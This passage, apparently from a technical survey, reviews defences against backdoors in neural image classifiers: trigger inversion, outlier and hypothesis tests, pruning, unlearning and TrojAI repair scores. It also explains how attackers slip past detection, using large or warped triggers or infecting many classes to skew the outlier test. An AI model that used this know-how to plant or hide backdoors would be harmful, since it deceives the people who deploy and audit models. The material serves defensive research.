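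With three classes, the MAD is the smaller of the two gaps between neighbouring sizes. Sizes of 70, 80 and 83 give a MAD of 3 and an anomaly index of 2.25 for the smallest trigger, although these sizes give no reason to suspect a backdoor.

With only ten classes, small random differences in the search results can still change the verdict. If a clean class of size 60 replaces the infected class in the invented model, its index is 1.59 and the model passes. Starting from different random values, the search might return 80 instead of 75 for one class and 90 instead of 95 for another. The median would stay at 83.5, but the MAD would drop from 10 to 6.5. The class of size 60 would then score 2.44 with its trigger unchanged, and the clean model would be flagged.

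Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019), in *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, measured how often Neural Cleanse flags clean models. They trained 25 clean models on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and ran four variants of the method on each. Three variants flagged 16%, 24% and 28% of the clean models, not far from the 21% that the normal distribution would suggest. The fourth flagged only 4%, but it missed 12% of the models that had a backdoor working on all classes, while the other three caught them all. Each rate is based on only 25 models. The original method might also have done better or worse, because Xiang and colleagues used a fixed λ and searched for patterns that work on 80% of the images (50% in the fourth variant) instead of more than 99%.

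Moving the threshold may not solve the problem. Qiu and colleagues trained clean and infected versions of four larger networks on CIFAR-10 and on GTSRB, using a small, simple trigger. The threshold of 2 separated the clean and infected versions in only one of the eight cases. In two of the GTSRB cases both versions scored above 2, and in the other five cases both scored below it. The gap also tended to shrink as the networks got deeper.

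### Large triggers and several infected classes

A backdoor can also go undetected if its trigger is too large. Wang and colleagues tested this on GTSRB by enlarging the white square from 4 by 4 pixels to 16 by 16, a quarter of the image. The recovered trigger grew with the planted one. Once the square was larger than 14 by 14, the target class's index fell below 2 and the method could no longer distinguish it from the clean classes.

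The largest trigger the test can catch depends mostly on the size of the clean classes' triggers. In the invented model the cutoff is 53.8, so a backdoor escapes if its recovered trigger is larger than that. If every clean trigger were twice as large, the median, the MAD and the cutoff would all double. Wang and colleagues expect clean triggers to be larger in models with more classes, and their tests fit this. They could detect triggers covering up to 18% of the image on MNIST, which has ten classes, and up to 39% on YouTube Face, which has 1,283. A person would easily notice a sticker over a fifth of a traffic sign but might miss a faint pattern over the whole image. Wang and colleagues leave open whether an attacker could enlarge a trigger without making it more visible.

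An attacker can also infect several classes, each with its own trigger, and the extra outliers can raise the MAD. Suppose four of the ten invented classes are infected, so the sizes are 12, 14, 15, 16, 82, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. The median is still 83.5, but four of the ten distances are now around 70, which raises the MAD from 10 to 21.5. The smallest trigger scores 2.24, and the other three infected classes also score just above 2.

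With a fifth infected class, the sizes are 12, 14, 15, 16, 18, 85, 90, 95, 100 and 110. The median is now 51.5, between the two groups, and every class is far from it. The MAD is 38, and the smallest trigger has an index of 0.70. The highest index, 1.04, belongs to the clean class of size 110. If the attacker infects more than half of the classes, the clean ones become the outliers, but the rule ignores them because their triggers are unusually large.

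The theoretical limit is therefore half, but in practice the test failed below that. The table gives the limits that Wang and colleagues found for both kinds of attack. They reported no size limit for PubFig.

| Model | Classes | Largest detectable trigger (share of image) | Most infected classes detected | Share of all classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 10 | 18% | 3 | 30% |
| GTSRB | 43 | 19% | 8 | 18.6% |
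| PubFig | 65 | – | 24 | 36.9% |
| YouTube Face | 1,283 | 39% | 375 | 29.2% |

In MNIST, GTSRB and PubFig, an attacker could give every class its own trigger without reducing clean accuracy. In YouTube Face, the average attack success rate dropped noticeably once more than 15.6% of the classes had a trigger. The ease of infecting many classes weakens the assumption that attackers will leave most classes clean to avoid discovery. Past a certain number, extra backdoors even make this test less likely to detect the attack.

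The trigger search still worked when the outlier test failed. In GTSRB, every infected class had a smaller recovered trigger than every clean class, and the recovered triggers looked like the planted ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that a cautious defender could inspect the triggers herself. If she saw a crisp coloured square in the same corner for 13 classes, she could recognise the backdoor without an anomaly index. However, checking hundreds of classes by eye would be slow, and the verdict would depend on her judgement.

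### Hypothesis tests on pairs of classes

Xiang and colleagues argue that Neural Cleanse compares too few trigger sizes, because in a model with K classes it can judge the smallest against only K − 1 others. They instead search every ordered pair of classes, which gives 90 pairs for ten classes. For each pair, they look for a small change to the pixel values that moves at least 80% of the images in the first class into the second. The search also covers source-specific backdoors, which work only on inputs from certain classes.

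They then turn the sizes into a p-value, the probability that a clean model would produce a result at least this extreme. For ten classes, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Take the reciprocal of each of the 90 sizes, so that an unusually small change becomes an unusually large number.
2. Set aside the nine largest reciprocals. A backdoor with one target class can affect at most nine pairs, so these are the ones it could have distorted.
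3. Fit a Gamma distribution, a skewed curve for positive numbers, to the other 81. The fit allows for the fact that these 81 all lie below the nine set aside.
4. Let r be the largest of all 90 reciprocals and G(r) the probability, under the fitted curve, that one clean pair has a reciprocal no larger than r. The p-value is 1 − G(r)^90. Flag the model if it is below 0.05.

The exponent accounts for multiple testing. If a single clean pair had a 1 in 1,000 chance of a reciprocal above r, the p-value would be 1 − 0.999^90, or about 0.086, and the model would pass because this is above the 0.05 threshold. The model is flagged only if that chance is below about 1 in 1,750. In principle, the defender can also choose her false alarm rate by changing the threshold, which she can't do with the anomaly index.

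That assumes the 90 reciprocals are independent, although many of the class pairs share a source or a target, and that the Gamma curve is accurate in its extreme tail, where the defender has almost no data to fit it to. Errors can also arise when the model already confuses two classes, because a small change is then enough to move an input from one to the other. Xiang and colleagues offer an optional correction that estimates how much the existing confusion reduces the change needed and adds that amount to the measured size.

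The test by Xiang and colleagues flagged none of the 25 clean CIFAR-10 models. On models with a backdoor that worked on only one source class, it found the backdoor and the correct source and target classes in 92% to 100% of cases. The variants of Neural Cleanse succeeded in 16% to 64% of cases, although they only had to name the target class. Standard Neural Cleanse is not claimed to find source-specific backdoors, so the comparison on clean models is fairer. Even that comparison doesn't separate the effect of the new statistics from that of the new search, because Xiang and colleagues changed both.

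The main drawback is the amount of computation, because a model with K classes requires K(K − 1) searches, or more than 1.6 million for YouTube Face.

*Reverse Engineering Imperceptible Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes a variant that tests each class in turn as the possible target. It fits the curve to the pairs that don't have this class as their target, then calculates a p-value for the pairs that do. It then replaces the smallest p-value, p, with 1 − (1 − p)^K to correct for testing K classes. With ten classes, the smallest p-value must fall to about 0.005 for the corrected value to reach 0.05.

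### Comparing the model with a repaired copy

All of these rules use a model's other classes to define what is normal. Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023), in *Pick your Poison*, instead compare the model with a repaired copy of itself. Their method, Calibrated Trigger Inversion, first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on a small set of trusted images, preserving its accuracy while changing its internal representations enough to break a backdoor.

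For each class, the defender then searches for a trigger that makes the suspect model assign images to that class, while the repaired copy still classifies the same altered images correctly. The second requirement rules out patterns that would fool any similar network, because they fool the copy too. The remaining patterns should exploit something the repair removed.

The score doesn't depend on trigger size. Lukas and Kerschbaum describe it as the difference in success rates before and after the repair, and a model's score is the highest among its classes. Their printed algorithm, presumably by mistake, subtracts the repaired copy's accuracy on triggered images, which would give a perfect backdoor trigger a score of zero. A large trigger or a second infected class therefore doesn't hide a backdoor as it can with the anomaly index, and the method can be used on a model with two classes.

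Lukas and Kerschbaum measured detection by the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen infected model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5. They got 0.76 for a BadNets attack with 50 poisoned images on CIFAR-10, and 0.97 for one with 4,000 on ImageNet. When they varied the number of poisoned images in patch attacks like these, their method beat Neural Cleanse every time. However, 0.76 is far from enough for a reliable verdict on a single model. The measure also doesn't depend on a threshold, so a defender can't use it to choose one or to work out how many clean models she would reject.

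The defender's fine-tuning must also remove the backdoor from the copy. Otherwise, both models respond to the trigger in the same way and the score stays low. Lukas and Kerschbaum could repair their infected CIFAR-10 models with trusted images equal to 1% of the training set, but the ImageNet models needed 2.5%.

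## Blocking or removing a backdoor once a trigger is recovered

Wang and colleagues point out that discarding an infected model isn't always practical. The defender's task may be so unusual that no one else offers a model for it, or the defender may have only some validation images, too few to train a replacement. They propose three ways to keep using the model. One is a filter that rejects inputs containing the trigger, and the other two change the network so that it stops responding to the trigger. All three rely on the recovered trigger, so they work best when it activates the same neurons as the planted one.

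### Filtering inputs

The filter measures the neurons that respond most strongly to the recovered trigger. The defender sets it up as follows:

1. Run clean images through the network with and without the recovered trigger, and rank the neurons in the second-to-last layer by how much the trigger raises their output.
2. Keep the top 1% of these neurons and calculate their average output for each clean image.
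3. Choose a threshold that only a small share of clean images exceed, such as 5%.
4. Reject any new input whose average is above the threshold, or give it a safe default class.

The GTSRB traffic-sign model has 512 neurons in that layer, so its filter relies on about five of them.

Wang and colleagues tested the filter on equal numbers of clean images and images with the planted trigger. At a threshold that rejected 5% of clean images, it missed less than 1.63% of triggered images in the four BadNets models, but 4.3% in one Trojan model and 28.5% in the other. In the Trojan models, it missed many more at thresholds that rejected fewer clean images. The filter probably did worse on these models because the recovered and planted triggers activate few of the same neurons, so the planted trigger acts mostly through neurons that the filter doesn't measure.

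A 5% false alarm rate is also high for a model in regular use. If ten of 10,000 inputs carried a trigger, the filter would reject about 500 ordinary inputs while trying to catch those ten. An attacker also has a good chance of getting past a filter that misses 28.5% of triggered inputs, because he can try again with another photograph. If attempts were independent, at least one of three would succeed 63% of the time. Wang and colleagues present the filter mainly as a way to gain time while the defender repairs the model.

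### Pruning neurons

To prune a neuron, the defender sets its output to 0 for every input. She ranks the neurons as she did for the filter, prunes them from the top down, and stops when the recovered trigger no longer works, to remove as little of the network as possible.

In the GTSRB model, pruning 30% of the layer's neurons (about 154) brought the attack success rate close to 0 and reduced clean accuracy by 5.06 points. Although the top five neurons were enough to activate the backdoor by themselves, Wang and colleagues say many more had to be pruned because lower-ranked neurons can still activate it once the top ones are gone.

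Pruning 10% to 30% of the layer also worked in the MNIST and PubFig models. In the YouTube Face model, however, pruning that reduced the attack success rate to 1.6% also reduced clean accuracy from 97.55% to 81.4%. The layer is small in that model, and many of the neurons involved in the backdoor also help to recognise faces.

Wang and colleagues got much better results by pruning the last convolutional layer, an earlier layer that applies the same small filters at every position in the image. In all four BadNets models, pruning no more than 8% of the neurons reduced the attack success rate to below 1% and lowered accuracy by less than 0.8 points. A defender can't know in advance which layer will work best, but trying several takes little computation because pruning involves no training.

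Pruning failed to remove the backdoor from the Trojan Square model. After Wang and colleagues pruned 30% of the neurons, the recovered trigger worked on only 10.1% of images, but the planted trigger still worked on 87.3%. A real defender, who wouldn't have the planted trigger, could measure only the first figure and might conclude that the backdoor was nearly gone.

If a defender uses the recovered trigger both to choose which neurons to prune and to test the result, she learns only whether the network still responds to that trigger. She could learn more by running the trigger search again on the pruned network. A new small trigger for the same class would show that the repair was incomplete. Finding none would be weaker evidence that the repair worked, because the search can miss a trigger that exists.

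### Unlearning the trigger

The other repair is unlearning, which trains the network to give the correct answer when the trigger is present. Training determines which weights change, so the defender doesn't have to identify the neurons responsible. Wang and colleagues took 10% of the original training images, stamped the recovered trigger on a fifth of them, and kept the correct label for every image. They then fine-tuned the model for one epoch, a single pass through these images. For GTSRB, this meant about 3,500 images, about 700 of them with the trigger. For PubFig, they used all the training images because there were so few.

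Neural Cleanse repeated the procedure with the planted trigger in place of the recovered one, and again with clean images only. The table gives the planted trigger's attack success rate in each case.

| Model | Before repair | Unlearning with recovered trigger | Unlearning with planted trigger | Fine-tuning on clean images only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.90% | 0.57% | 0.29% | 93.37% |
| GTSRB | 97.40% | 0.14% | 0.19% | 95.69% |
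| YouTube Face | 97.20% | 6.70% | 0.0% | 95.10% |
| PubFig | 97.03% | 6.09% | 1.41% | 93.30% |
| Trojan Square | 99.90% | 3.70% | 0.0% | 10.91% |
| Trojan Watermark | 97.60% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% |

Fine-tuning the BadNets models on clean images alone leaves the attack success rate above 93%, while adding the recovered trigger to the fine-tuning data reduces it to 6.70% or less.

Some of the backdoor remains in the two repaired BadNets face models. The repaired YouTube Face model still classifies 6.70% of triggered images as the target, compared with less than 0.1% for random guessing among 1,283 people. Unlearning with the planted trigger instead of the recovered one reduced this rate to 0.0%, so the remaining effect seems to come from the difference between the two triggers.

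The Trojan models are weaker evidence for unlearning with a recovered trigger. Unlearning worked much better than pruning on these models, as Wang and colleagues conclude, but fine-tuning on clean images alone also removed most or all of the backdoor. They suggest that the Trojan Attack depends on a few carefully adjusted neurons, which a little ordinary training can reset, whereas BadNets changes weights in every layer.

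Unlearning had little effect on clean accuracy in most models. The largest loss was in the GTSRB model, from 96.51% to 92.91%. Fine-tuning that model on clean images alone reduced accuracy further, to 92.02%, so the loss probably comes from retraining on a small sample and not from the triggered images. Accuracy rose in both Trojan models. In Trojan Square it reached 79.20%, slightly above the network's accuracy before the attack.

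Unlearning requires more computation than pruning, but one to two orders of magnitude less than training a new model. It also worked on the noisy square triggers, reducing their attack success rate to below 4.2%. When Wang and colleagues gave each of the 43 GTSRB classes its own trigger, which was too many for the outlier test to detect, unlearning every recovered trigger reduced the average attack success rate to 2.83%. A defender can therefore repair a model without first identifying the infected classes, but has to search for a trigger in every class and retrain the model to unlearn them all.

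### Several triggers for one class

An attacker can also give one class several triggers. The search returns one pattern per class, so the defender may remove one trigger and leave the others working. To test this, Wang and colleagues planted nine white-square triggers with the same target class in a GTSRB model. The squares were in the four corners, along the four edges and in the centre of the image, and each had an attack success rate above 90%.

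As expected, one round of detection and unlearning found and removed only one of the triggers. After three rounds, all nine triggers had attack success rates below 5%. The same procedure reduced the success rate of every trigger to below 1% in MNIST, 5% in YouTube Face and 4% in PubFig.

Three rounds recovered at most three patterns, so unlearning some of the squares must have weakened others. This is plausible because the squares differed only in position. An attacker could choose nine triggers with different shapes and colours, and Wang and colleagues did not test whether unlearning one of those would affect the rest. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of the TrojAI programme, still lists several triggers for one class among the cases where trigger inversion can work poorly.

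The defender would naturally stop once the outlier test no longer flags any class, but a remaining trigger could still work if its recovered version is too large for the test to flag.

### Unlearning as a minimax problem

Repeated rounds of searching and unlearning resemble a game in which one side looks for a pattern that fools the model and the other trains the model to resist it. I-BAU, which Zeng and colleagues introduced in 2022, turns this into a single optimisation problem. The name stands for implicit backdoor adversarial unlearning. Let θ be the model's weights, and let H(θ, δ) be the average loss on clean images after adding the same pattern δ to all of them, with each image keeping its correct class. The defender looks for weights that solve

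min over θ of [ max over δ of H(θ, δ) ], where the size of δ is at most C

The inner maximum is the worst loss that any one pattern of limited size can cause. The outer minimum chooses weights that make this worst case as mild as possible. The defender alternates between the two:

1. Keep the weights fixed and adjust δ for a few steps to increase the loss.
2. Keep the resulting pattern and change the weights to reduce the loss, taking into account that the worst pattern will change along with the weights.
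3. Search for a new pattern against the updated weights, and repeat.

The word "implicit" refers to the second step. Write δ*(θ) for the pattern that the search finds for weights θ. The gradient that the defender needs is then

∂H/∂θ + (dδ*/dθ)ᵀ · ∂H/∂δ

The first term gives the effect of changing the weights while the pattern stays the same, and the second accounts for the change in the pattern. If the search reached an exact maximum inside the size limit, ∂H/∂δ would be zero and so would the second term, but a few steps of search usually stop short of that point. The defender could find dδ*/dθ by backpropagating through every step of the search, but this takes a lot of memory. I-BAU instead uses the implicit function theorem to estimate it from the second derivatives of H at the final pattern.

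Unlike Neural Cleanse, this method doesn't require knowing the target class, because the pattern only has to make the model wrong. It therefore needs no separate search for each class and no outlier test. However, the defender has to choose the size limit C without knowing how large the planted trigger is. The formula also covers only triggers that add the same pattern to every image. Training might not remove a backdoor triggered by slightly warping the image, since warping changes the pixel values differently in each image.

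### Pruning neurons that are sensitive to small changes

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP), which Wu and Wang introduced in 2021, also sets up a contest between two sides but changes the network's neurons instead of its inputs. It assumes that some neurons in an infected model have little effect on clean images but can push the output towards the target class when they become active. Slightly strengthening these neurons could therefore cause errors even when no trigger is present. ANP looks for neurons with this weakness:

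1. Give every neuron a mask value of 1, which multiplies its incoming weights. This is a mask over neurons and has nothing to do with the mask over pixels in Neural Cleanse.
2. Find the small proportional changes to the neurons' weights and biases that most increase the loss on clean images. A bias is a constant that a neuron adds to its weighted sum.
3. Adjust the masks, within the range from 0 to 1, to reduce a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the loss under those changes.
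4. Repeat the second and third steps, then prune the neurons whose masks have fallen below a threshold.

The ordinary loss makes the method less likely to prune neurons that the model needs for its real task. The defender needs only clean images and doesn't use a recovered trigger, so errors in trigger recovery can't affect the pruning.

In an independent test, ANP removed some backdoors and left others almost untouched. The test, in *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (Iwahana, Yamasaki and colleagues, 2025), compared ANP with several other repairs, including the paper's own, and gave the defender 5% of the training data. The six attacks were BadNets; the Trojan Attack; Blend, which lays a faint picture over the whole image; WaNet, which warps the image slightly; IAB, which computes a different trigger for each image; and Lira, which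 learns a trigger that is hard to see. The table shows attack success rates for an 18-layer network, ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10.

| Attack | Before repair | After ANP | After the method of Iwahana and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100.00% | 2.67% | 10.88% |
| Trojan Attack | 100.00% | 100.00% | 0.98% |
| Blend | 99.91% | 91.12% | 1.69% |
| WaNet | 99.59% | 1.48% | 0.52% |
| IAB | 98.81% | 0.83% | 0.38% |
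| Lira | 99.98% | 99.93% | 0.11% |

ANP's results also depended heavily on the network. With a 50-layer network on the same images, ANP reduced average clean accuracy from 92.20% to 33.81%, making the model useless. Iwahana and colleagues chose the settings for every method themselves, so a defender who tuned ANP for that network might have avoided this drop. But a defender with no triggered images would find it hard to tell which settings work.

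The method of Iwahana and colleagues applies the reasoning behind Neural Cleanse inside the network. For each class, it computes the shortest vector that, when added to the output of the second-to-last layer, makes the network assign every clean image to that class. Only one linear layer follows, so the problem is convex, and a standard solver can find its single minimum, avoiding the local minima that make Neural Cleanse's trigger sizes unreliable. If one class has an unusually short vector, the defender fine-tunes the model to classify images correctly both with and without that vector.

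The change to the inner layer doesn't have to correspond to any possible image, so unlike Neural Cleanse, this method doesn't produce a picture of a trigger. It still needs an outlier threshold. Iwahana and colleagues flagged classes more than 2 standard deviations below the mean on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB, but used 3.5 on TinyImageNet, which has 200 classes. A clean TinyImageNet model had a class 2.45 standard deviations below the mean, which a threshold of 2 would have flagged.

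Another method in the comparison, SAU, trains the model against computed adversarial examples, much as I-BAU does. It reduced the average attack success rate to 1.14% on CIFAR-10 and 0.09% on GTSRB, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.8 and 1.4 points, respectively. FT-SAM reduced the average attack success rate to 2.02% on CIFAR-10, but on GTSRB it left the backdoor from BadNets, one of the simplest attacks, working on 100% of triggered images.

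### Alternative triggers after a repair

Each of these tests measures the attack success rate of the planted trigger. Abad, Franch and colleagues (2026), in *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor*, argue that this is the wrong measure, because a repaired model may ignore the planted trigger and still respond to "alternative triggers", which are other patterns that activate the same backdoor.

To find them, Abad and colleagues first estimate what the backdoor does inside the network. They average the output of the layer before the classifier over clean images, do the same for those images with the planted trigger, and take the difference between the two averages. Scaled to length 1, this difference is the backdoor direction, d. For each image, they then look for a slightly altered version x′ that maximises

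−ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + β · (φ(x′) · d)

The first term rises with the model's confidence in the target class. In the second term, φ(x′) is the layer's output for the altered image, and its product with d measures how far that output lies along the backdoor direction. The weight β balances the two terms. Each pixel can change by at most a fixed amount, which ranges from 8 to 32 on the 0 to 255 scale in the main tests.

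They applied this search to CIFAR-10 models after two kinds of repair. BAN, a 2024 method related to ANP, fine-tunes the model while adding adversarial noise to its neurons. NAD fine-tunes the infected model to match the internal responses of a clean one. The table shows attack success rates after each repair, where random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%.

| Attack | Planted trigger after BAN | Alternative triggers after BAN | Planted trigger after NAD | Alternative triggers after NAD |
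|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 11.73% | 80.88% | 8.92% | 63.38% |
| WaNet | 8.58% | 81.96% | 10.37% | 68.06% |
| Blend | 9.44% | 87.48% | 7.86% | 79.11% |
| Input-Aware (IAB) | 21.13% | 74.22% | 10.43% | 85.02% |

Abad and colleagues also tested unlearning with the planted trigger itself, the best case for a defender who uses trigger inversion. The planted trigger's success rate fell to about chance for every attack except Input-Aware, but alternative triggers often still worked. Unlearning the alternative triggers didn't help much either. In a CIFAR-10 model with a BadNets backdoor, they still worked on 97.70% of images afterwards, and triggers found by a new search worked on 97.24%.

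These results show that the repaired models are easy to fool, but they don't show that the backdoor is the reason. The search computes a separate change for each image, as an adversarial attack on a clean network would. Abad and colleagues checked that the planted triggers don't work on clean models, but they don't report running the search on clean models. Without that comparison, it's unclear how much of the 63% to 87% success rate in the table comes from the backdoor.

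They try to rule out ordinary adversarial examples by rewarding movement along the backdoor direction. However, they find that moving along this direction mainly raises the target class's score. Any change that makes the model choose that class might therefore move the layer's output in roughly the same direction, whether or not it uses the backdoor. A standard adversarial search that ignored the direction also succeeded, reaching 98.18% on the unrepaired BadNets model with changes of at most 8 steps per pixel.

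Abad and colleagues say the strongest evidence would be a single alternative trigger that works across many images and models, and they leave finding one to future work. Such a trigger would also matter more in practice, because an attacker who has to use the model's weights to calculate a new change for every image could attack a clean model in much the same way.

Trojan Square is a clearer case of a backdoor surviving an apparent repair, because the attacker's fixed trigger kept working after the recovered one had mostly stopped. Together, the two studies suggest testing a repaired model both with the trigger used for the repair and with new trigger searches, and running the same searches on a clean model for comparison.

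### Repairs in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI began with detection and added the repair of infected models in its second phase, from 2022. Its evaluators wanted one score that would penalise both a backdoor that still works and a model that the repair has damaged. Reese and colleagues call this score fidelity. If A is the attack success rate and C the clean accuracy, then

fidelity = ((A before − A after) / A before) × (C after / C before)

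For a clean model, the first factor is set to 1, so the score measures only how much accuracy the model retains. Using Wang and colleagues' figures, we get a score of 0.96 for unlearning in the GTSRB model and 0.02 for fine-tuning it on clean images. Pruning the second-to-last layer of the YouTube Face model scores 0.82, because it stopped the attack but reduced the model's accuracy by a sixth.

PSMA, the highest-scoring image method that Reese and colleagues describe, doesn't use a recovered trigger. It adds a second network that compares the suspect model's internal responses to a new input with its responses to 300 reference images. One version rejects suspicious inputs, much like the filter in Neural Cleanse. The other corrects the internal responses so that the model can still give the right answer. The research institute SRI trained PSMA on 288 traffic-sign classifiers, half of them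 infected, and tested it in a later round of the programme.

| Method | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy, infected models | Clean accuracy, clean models | Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight pruning | 24% | 71% | 51% | 0.52 |
| PSMA, rejecting inputs | 20% | 84% | 91% | 0.79 |
| PSMA, correcting responses | 7% | 96% | 98% | 0.94 |

Reese and colleagues give the last score as both 0.94 and 0.97, but only 0.94 is consistent with the other columns. Pruning left the clean models with only 51% accuracy, so repairing every model as a precaution is risky.

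PSMA's results depend on having many similar models already known to be infected or clean, which few defenders have. They also depend on the reference images. In a separate test, replacing these with images from another domain raised the attack success rate from 17.8% to 29.0%. PSMA runs a second network alongside the suspect model and leaves the backdoor in the model's weights, so the backdoor would still work in any copy used without the second network.

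Other TrojAI teams changed the model's weights, for example by making it unlearn its task and then retraining it on a few clean examples. For language models, SRI developed Tele-LoRA, which uses a model's responses to harmless sentences to predict a small set of weight changes that should suppress a backdoor. It saves memory because it doesn't have to compute gradients for the large model. However, the Tele-LoRA experiments that Reese and colleagues describe measured resistance to jailbreaks (prompts that bypass a model's safety training), not backdoor removal.

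Reese and colleagues recommend combining the two approaches, with a filter that takes little computation and rejects suspicious inputs immediately, and a slower repair that uses those inputs later. They still consider completely removing a backdoor without harming normal performance an unsolved scientific problem. The repairs in the programme reduced the threat, but defenders still couldn't be certain that a model was clean. Even a perfect fidelity score wouldn't make them certain, because it covers only the triggers that the evaluators planted and tested.

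## Searching for triggers that are not small patches

Neural Cleanse describes a trigger with one mask and one pattern, which suits a sticker. Together with the preference for small masks, this leads to four assumptions: the trigger puts the same content on every image, covers only a small area, changes each pixel independently of the pixels around it, and works on images from every class. An attacker can choose a trigger that violates any of these assumptions.

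### Four triggers that break the assumptions

A blended trigger lays a faint picture over the whole image. If the picture contributes a tenth of each pixel's colour, the altered image is 0.9 · x + 0.1 · Δ. Neural Cleanse can represent this trigger exactly, with a mask value of 0.1 everywhere. But on an image of 224 by 224 pixels, that mask has a norm of about 5,018, almost nine times that of the white square in the PubFig model. The trigger violates only the assumption that triggers are small, but the anomaly index depends entirely on the mask's norm.

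WaNet warps the whole image slightly. The attacker generates a coarse grid of random shifts, enlarges it smoothly to the size of the image, and moves every pixel by the shift at its position. The shifts are the same for all images, but the resulting colour changes depend on the image, so no single mask and pattern can reproduce them. A pixel in a plain blue sky stays blue because it takes its new colour from an equally blue neighbour, while a pixel at the edge of a road sign might turn from red to grey.

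WaNet's training also makes the backdoor hard to approximate. In the version that *CLIP-Inspector* tested, the attacker warps about 10% of the training images and labels them as the target class. Another 20% get a randomly disturbed version of the warp and keep their correct labels, so the network learns to ignore warps that only resemble the attacker's.

An input-dependent trigger changes from one image to the next, which breaks the assumption that the trigger is fixed. In LIRA, the attacker trains a second network to generate faint noise specific to each image. Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues (2025) describe the attacker's objective in *DeBackdoor*: ordinary images should keep their classes, images with their own noise added should be classified as the target class, and the noise should stay below a chosen visual limit.

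A source-specific backdoor might make a model classify stop signs as speed limit signs but leave other signs alone, and its trigger can be an ordinary small patch. Suppose a model has ten classes and the defender has equally many images of each. If she stamped the true trigger on all of them, it would seem to work on 20%, because the model would classify the source class's images as the target class, and the target class's own images already belong to it. Neural Cleanse requires more than 99%, so it has to look for a larger pattern that sends the other eight classes to the target as well.

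Guo, Tondi and Barni (2021) observed in *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* that a defence is aimed at particular attacks and tends to work well only if its assumptions about the attacker and the defender hold. This is mostly true of the later search methods, which relax some of Neural Cleanse's assumptions but usually add new ones.

### Better searches for patches

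Some methods still look for a small patch but try to find it more reliably. *TABOR* keeps the mask and pattern and adds penalties for four kinds of false trigger that the search tends to return:

- Large triggers. The penalty grows with the mask, and with any colour left in the pattern outside it.
- Scattered triggers. Differences between neighbouring pixels add to the penalty, which favours one solid shape.
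- Triggers that work by hiding the object. The model should still give the correct class when the trigger's area is blanked out.
- Triggers that only partly overlap the planted one. The recovered patch, on an otherwise blank image, should be enough to produce the target class.

These penalties assume a compact patch that the network recognises by itself, and the defender has to choose a weight for each of them.

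TopoTrigger, which SRI developed for TrojAI, penalises scattered triggers more directly, by their number of separate pieces. It also repeats the search and rewards each new result for differing from the earlier ones, since the first pattern it finds may not be the planted trigger. A trained classifier then classifies the model as infected or clean from the shapes and colours of the recovered triggers and how well they work. According to Reese and colleagues, its accuracy improved by about 10% each time the number of models used to train it rose tenfold. A defender therefore needs many models already known to be infected or clean.

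Tao and colleagues dropped the mask altogether, because multiplying it by the pattern made the search unreliable. Their pixel-wise search gives each pixel value one non-negative number to add, p, and another to subtract, n. The altered image is

x′ = x + p − n

with every value cut off at the darkest or brightest level allowed. The search minimises

ℓ(y_t, f(x′)) + λ · (S(p) + S(n))

where S is a smooth stand-in for the number of entries that aren't zero. It uses the S-shaped function tanh, which rises quickly and then flattens out. Once a pixel has changed noticeably, changing it further adds little to the penalty. The search therefore prefers changing one pixel by 100 levels to changing ten pixels by 10 levels each, although both changes have the same total size.

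This explains how the method found the much smaller patterns in Tao and colleagues' tests. It also makes the method depend more on one of the original assumptions, that a trigger changes few pixels, whereas a blended picture or a warp changes nearly all of them.

### Searching pairs of classes

A defender can look for a source-specific backdoor with the class-pair search of Xiang and colleagues, which uses images from one source class at a time. A model with N classes then requires roughly N times as many searches, so GTSRB, with 43 classes, requires 1,806 instead of 43. For YouTube Face, at the 14.6 seconds per search that Wang and colleagues measured, the total time would rise from 5.2 hours to about nine months. Each search would use fewer images and might finish sooner, but the defender would also need enough clean images of every person.

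K-Arm, from 2021, saves time by not finishing most of the searches. Its name refers to the K-armed bandit, a standard problem in which a gambler divides a fixed number of plays among slot machines without knowing which one pays best. In K-Arm, each machine corresponds to a class or a pair of classes, and each play is a few more steps of the search for its trigger. K-Arm usually continues with a candidate whose trigger is already small or is shrinking quickly, but it chooses partly at random, so it can return to one it passed over.

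The short search in Neural Cleanse can't do this, because it discards most of the classes after one ranking. Reese and colleagues describe two TrojAI models that show why the difference matters. In one, the target class had the smallest trigger after the first round. In the other, its trigger was larger than many others until the fifth round, and K-Arm found it because it also considers how fast a trigger is shrinking. K-Arm reduced scanning time by 62% to 99% compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, another trigger inversion method. It assumes that, early in the search, the planted trigger will be noticeably small or shrink noticeably fast.

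The number of combinations grows further in object detection, where a model draws boxes around several objects and assigns a class to each. The defender must consider which object the trigger affects, which class that object should become and which of the model's many candidate boxes to watch. Existing scanners, including Neural Cleanse, took 50 hours on average for one model. ODSCAN first selects a few likely pairs of classes, then focuses on the boxes that respond most strongly, and finishes in a few hundred seconds. On 594 models, it reached an average accuracy of 0.94, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from image classification. ODSCAN searches only for polygon triggers, which is reasonable for objects photographed in the street but excludes triggers that alter the whole scene.

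### Searching without weights or clean images

A company may let customers send inputs to a model without giving them its weights. A defender with only this access can't compute gradients, which every search described so far requires. Popovic and colleagues designed DeBackdoor for this case. It assumes that the defender has a few clean images and can see the probability the model gives each class.

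The obvious quantity to maximise is the attack success rate, but a slightly better trigger may not change the answer for any of the images, which leaves the rate where it was. DeBackdoor therefore uses a smoothed version. For each triggered image, let d be the probability of the candidate class minus the highest probability of any other class. The score to maximise is the average over all images of

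1 / (1 + e^(−s · d))

where s sets how sharply the score changes around d = 0. With s at 10, an image on which the candidate class trails by 0.1 contributes 0.27. If the gap closes, it contributes 0.5, and if the candidate class leads by 0.1, it contributes 0.73. The ordinary success rate would show no progress until the candidate class took the lead. With a suitable s, the two measures had a correlation of 0.9998.

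The search uses simulated annealing, a method that needs only the score:

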